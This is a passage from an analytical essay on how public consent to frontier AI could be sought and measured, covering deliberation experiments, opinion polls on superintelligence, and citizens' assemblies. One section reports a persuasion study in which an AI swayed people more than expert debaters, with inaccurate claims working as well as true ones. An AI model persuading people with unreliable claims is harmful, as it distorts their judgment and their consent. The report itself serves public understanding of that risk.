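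None of these reforms would give a vote to anyone outside the United States. The June directive applied to every foreigner, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that cyber defenders in allied countries were among those who lost access. Washington was entitled to control an American company's exports, but people in Warsaw and Nairobi had no say in the decision, and their governments learned of it when the models stopped working.

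Even after American officials stop objecting to a model, Brazil can forbid its sale there, and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually comply. In that limited sense, each country still gives its own permission. But Brazil's refusal would not protect a hospital in São Paulo from an attacker who used the model somewhere else, or affect how the developer trained its next model. American officials can accept risks on behalf of Americans, but many of the risks of a frontier model fall on people in other countries.

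Foreign governments can examine a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. It could warn the company but had no right to stop the launch. Even this access may not last. Conner says the secret framework leaves questions open, including whether it prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments.

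## What experiments and surveys show about public consent

In the summer of 2026, officials and companies decided which frontier models people could use, and no government put this to a vote. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have tried to ask the public more directly. Some recruit people, usually online, to work out how an AI system should behave. Others poll people on whether anyone should build superintelligence, or whether AI should take over decisions from officials.

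### Public rules for a chatbot

The best-documented exercise is still Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more useful but excluded some people whom AI will affect.

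Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals that this kind of training could not carry out, such as one that AI should report illegal activity.

To choose among these statements, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups, each made up of people who voted similarly. They multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other group that agreed, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. The larger group contained roughly two-thirds of the participants. If everyone in it agreed with a statement but only half of the smaller group did, more than 80 per cent of all participants would have agreed, but the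 statement would score 0.5 and fail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring softens this by letting either group block a statement, but it doesn't help people who are outvoted within their own group.

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's list had 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list, and trained a model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other across nine social categories and did equally well at language and mathematics. So public principles need not make a model worse. But the result doesn't show public consent to more capable models, because participants had no say in whether Anthropic should train them.

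In May 2023, OpenAI announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding AI's rules democratically, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what the winners had learned by January 2024. Many found that public views changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most struggled to reach people with poor internet access. One team produced guidelines for AI assistants that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But each of its sessions included a few people who thought any restriction on an assistant's answers was wrong, and majority voting overrode them.

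The grants led to a larger exercise, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. That figure may overstate how well the rulebook matches the participants' views, because earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted it. OpenAI's staff then drafted changes with the help of AI, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not ask the participants whether the drafts reflected what they had meant.

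### AI mediators and worldwide panels

Groups take time to agree partly because someone has to listen to everyone and draft a text they can all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system built to do this, called the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Participants write their opinions on a political question, the system drafts a common statement, the participants criticise it, and the system revises it.

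Across the experiments, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, whereas Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people simply read one another's opinions. The system wrote its statements in seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

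The time saved is small compared with the months that governments spend on a law, and no authority had promised to act on any group's statement. It is also unclear whether people understood each other or merely accepted a well-written paragraph. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships on which deliberation depends.

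A citizens' assembly involves fewer people but gives them much more time. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss AI over three weekends. Their conclusions were advisory. More recent projects have mostly consulted more people for less time. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in an AI system, and over 70 per cent across the groups agreed on the answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* summarises a workshop where one project reported using an AI moderator to interview 81,000 people worldwide. Other participants warned that such a moderator has real power over the result, because it chooses the follow-up questions and how to convey the answers.

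The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from some 70 countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 participants, with a new round every other month. According to the project's *Democracy and AI*, Meta, the Canadian developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to check their assumptions and plan tests of AI models. This is the organisation's own account of its success, and it names no release that the results stopped or changed. It aims to make public input a standard part of how frontier systems are "evaluated and authorized" by 2027.

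### Inputs and control

On Ovadya and colleagues' scale, public advice is Level 1, and the public's answer is binding from Level 3 upward. The table shows where these exercises and the board that reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts fall on the scale.

| Exercise | Participants | What happened to the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | A research model, and one clause in a deployed model | 1 |
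| OpenAI's grants | Recruited separately by ten teams | Lessons about method, and a new team at OpenAI | 1 at most |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some changes to the rulebook, after company review | 1 |
| Habermas Machine | 5,734 people | Research findings | None, as no authority was involved |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people a round | Companies and governments consulted it | 1 |
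| Meta's Oversight Board, on single posts | A small appointed board | Meta must comply | 4 |

The Oversight Board has the most power of any body in the table, but its designers did not intend it to represent the public. The panels that are meant to represent the public can only give advice.

Ovadya and colleagues judge the quality of a process separately, by asking whether participants are representative, informed and given time to deliberate, whether the authority can legally bind itself, and whether outsiders accept the result. They think the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision greatly affects people who cannot reasonably opt out. Few decisions fit that description better than the decision to build superintelligence, but none of the companies in the table asked about it in their exercises.

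Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, welcome the companies' experiments but insist that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Their central objection is that a company inviting public input has already chosen the agenda and the points at which it will take advice. It may ask how its chatbot should discuss vaccines without asking whether to train the next model. They also expect investors to prevail where the public interest conflicts with the return on tens of billions of dollars. They want the public to decide first whether it wants AGI at all. If it does, they favour a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

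Ovadya and colleagues reply that imperfect exercises build the knowledge and organisation that stronger ones will need, and that handing over too much power at once can backfire. OpenAI's record partly supports this. Within about two years it went from funding prototypes to changing its own rulebook, but its staff kept the final say. Moving to Level 2 would not have required any new technique, because the company could have announced beforehand the grounds on which it might reject a proposal and adopted everything else. Practice has improved the methods but has not so far transferred any power, as Lazar and Pascal would have predicted.

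### Polls on limiting superintelligence

Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. When asked how such AI should be developed, 30 per cent said never, 34 per cent said only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and 16 per cent favoured normal business development or going as fast as possible.

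The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent of respondents chose the fastest option for AI development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95 per cent includes people who were content to leave development to ordinary business and people who were unsure.

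The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* shows how much depends on the alternatives that a pollster offers. Its June 2026 survey made 1,007 likely American voters choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no rules | 63% | 17% |

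A campaigner could therefore report that 63 per cent of voters prefer a ban or that only 21 per cent do. The word "temporary" in the last pair may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from which alternative to the ban voters were offered.

Each organisation found majority support for roughly the policy it promotes. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition, while the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presents standards as the sensible course between a ban and no rules. Their figures are closer than the headlines suggest. Firm opponents made up 30 per cent of adults in one poll and 21 per cent of likely voters in the other. A further 34 per cent would allow superhuman AI once somebody had shown it to be safe, which is very close to a strict safety standard.

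Answers also depend on what the question calls the technology. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked Americans whether creating "AI" would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 49.5 per cent disagreed. A respondent thinking of a translation app could easily give that answer and still oppose superintelligence. Opinion is less divided on government regulation. Of 1,320 Americans whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed in June and July, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 58 per cent of Republicans.

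People will also endorse contradictory policies when asked about each separately. Among AI workers in the Bryson Gillette survey, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have backed both. On this evidence, most Americans want some restraint on superintelligence, but it is much less clear how much they want, and agreement with one sentence in a poll is poor evidence of a settled view.

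### A treaty, and machines in place of officials

There is less evidence on public support for an international treaty. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators were the top answers. But respondents could choose scientists without supporting a treaty. A useful question would specify what people would have to accept under one, perhaps foreign inspectors in American data centres or a cap that applied even if some countries stayed out.

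In the same survey, 59 per cent considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, which suggests that such details would matter. Some people who want a halt presumably also fear losing a race, and might support a treaty that bound China but oppose a halt by America alone. A treaty would also need the Chinese government's consent, and American polls cannot measure what people in China would accept.

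People's answers about replacing officials with AI differ by a factor of ten depending on how the question is worded. The Collective Intelligence Project included several versions of the question in its ninth Global Dialogue, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

| Statement or option | Share agreeing |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for me than my elected representatives | 36.6% |
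| I would most like an AI to make community decisions on my behalf | 3.7% |
| I would most like another person to make them on my behalf | 8.4% |
| I would most like to decide, with an AI helping me understand the issues | 49.7% |
| Even if AI is more accurate, it should never decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% |
| Even if AI is more accurate, it should never set a criminal sentence | 70.6% |

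The first statement is about ability and the second is about who should have the power. Most people who thought an AI could do better still did not want it to decide, which is close to Estlund's view that expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. They were not much more willing to let another person decide for them, so the result reflects a wish to take part as much as distrust of machines. The result is about community decisions, though, and the same people might be willing to leave monetary policy to somebody else.

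Trusting a chatbot more than a politician is very different from wanting it to govern, but even the organisation that runs the survey has confused the two ideas. *Democracy and AI* says that 58 per cent agreed AI could make better decisions than local representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* gives 37 per cent for nearly the same statement, and uses 58 per cent for the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports nearly 38 per cent from the fourth round.

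The participants were not representative of the world's population. The organisers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, and two-thirds of those in the ninth round were under 35. The sample also over-represented city dwellers and people comfortable with technology. These groups may be more willing than others to let AI decide, so the share of people worldwide who want an AI to make community decisions could be even lower.

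A British survey with a broader sample found more hostility. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a poll of more than 2,000 adults by the research firm Opinium for Nesta, an innovation charity. About 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector, and 40 per cent trusted public bodies to use it responsibly. The first statement combines two claims, so someone who thought AI was dangerous but useful for hospital appointments had no good way to answer.

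### How anyone would measure "strong public buy-in"

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban that would be lifted only with broad scientific consensus on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, and its unusually mixed supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry. More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the launch on 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000.

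Signatures show that opposition crosses party lines, but they cannot measure buy-in because only supporters sign, and the statement supplies no other measure.

The institute's own poll shows why the threshold for public buy-in matters. In it, 34 per cent of American adults wanted to wait until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, 16 per cent already favoured development, 30 per cent said "never" and another 16 per cent had no clear position. If scientists did agree, the first two groups would together make up half of adults, while those who said "never" might stay opposed. Half could count as buy-in under a simple majority rule but would fall well short of two-thirds. Depending on the threshold, which nobody has set, the second condition might add almost nothing to the first or might keep the ban in place for decades.

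Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, the scientific condition matters most. A signatory who objects to superintelligence on religious grounds would probably give more weight to what the public wants. The statement's vagueness presumably helped such different people to sign it, but a law would have to choose between their interpretations. By September 2026 the institute's head was pressing for more immediate measures. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) asked every country for four things, none of which concerns how to measure public consent: compulsory licensing, liability for companies and executives, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and the exclusion of firms that failed to comply.

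A workable test would need to set the question, the sample and the required majority before anyone knew the result. It would also need to poll people more than once, months apart, because OpenAI's grant winners found that opinions changed quickly. Otherwise a government that wanted the ban lifted could commission a poll every month, adjust the wording, and stop at the first favourable answer.

### Consent formed with AI help

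People asked to approve superintelligence would probably discuss it with a chatbot. That might help, since few voters have time to read the technical arguments. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 77 per cent of those who answered the question said a personalised AI report would make them more likely to take part in a community decision. But the AI writing the report could also argue for one side more persuasively than anyone on the other side.

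*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included world champion debaters who had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000.

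| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Coached debaters, with the AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised about three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

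The AI seems to have won because it said so much more. It replied almost instantly, averaged 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, it made about 12 claims and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

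Consent can still be valid after persuasion, since people often change their minds for good reasons. But a false explanation would have moved the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study about as easily as a true one. If voters cannot filter out errors, the soundness of their approval depends on whoever built and instructed the AI. In a vote on authorising a frontier model, that could be the company asking for permission. The company could influence the vote without lying, by choosing which positions its models argue for.

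The effect also fades. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A vote held the day after a burst of AI advocacy could therefore record a majority that would disappear within months. A second vote can correct this if the permission is reversible, but it may come too late for superintelligence, so it would be wiser to hold two votes several months apart before anyone acts.

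The experiments are limited because the participants were online volunteers, the conversations were in text with strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade. A voter who asks a chatbot for both sides of an argument may fare better, and the effects of two AIs arguing opposite cases might partly cancel out. Advocates of a ban could also use persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap advocacy might help small campaigns compete with rich ones, and accurate AI could leave citizens better informed than ordinary political advertising does.

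Some safeguards follow fairly directly from the results. An assembly could give its members AI tools that work at human speed, have independent experts check the factual claims, and let rival developers' models answer the same questions. It could also keep AI out of the last step. One of OpenAI's grant teams found that people trusted an AI-assisted process when it included human steps, such as expert review of the drafts or a final vote. This is encouraging, but trust in a process does not show that people have judged the claims correctly.

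### From a sample to a binding decision

Governments could consult the public about frontier AI much faster than they negotiate treaties. The AI Policy Institute completed its June interviews in two days, and Bryson Gillette took a week. The Global Dialogues reach people in dozens of countries every two months. Even with time to draft fair questions and brief participants, a government could learn the considered view of a representative sample within weeks.

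That view would still have no legal force unless a legislature had acted beforehand. A law might, for example, provide for 500 residents drawn by lot to meet within 30 days of a model passing a stated capability threshold, hear evidence and vote on the model's release. Their decision would stand unless parliament overturned it within a fortnight. This would combine the automatic start of Level 4 with the veto of Level 2 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. The law would also have to make the company wait, because otherwise the company could release the model while the residents were still hearing evidence.

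Ireland's experience shows that an advisory assembly can lead to a binding decision, though the later steps may take longer than the assembly itself. In November 2016, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly selected people, chaired by a judge, began considering Ireland's constitutional ban on abortion. It voted for change the following April, after about five months. A parliamentary committee then reviewed its recommendations, and voters approved the change in a referendum in May 2018, thirteen months after the assembly's vote. These later steps gave the decision its authority, because 99 people could not change the constitution for everyone else and the referendum let the rest of the electorate reject the change. A statute passed in advance could shorten this process for AI, but people who had never heard of the 500 residents might reasonably ask why they should accept the result.

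A clear public vote for limits could make it easier for a government to ratify a treaty, but other states would still have to agree to the text and ratify it themselves. The Global Dialogues come closest to consulting everyone whom a frontier model might affect. However, they average about 16 participants per country, which is too few to show what any one country's citizens would accept.
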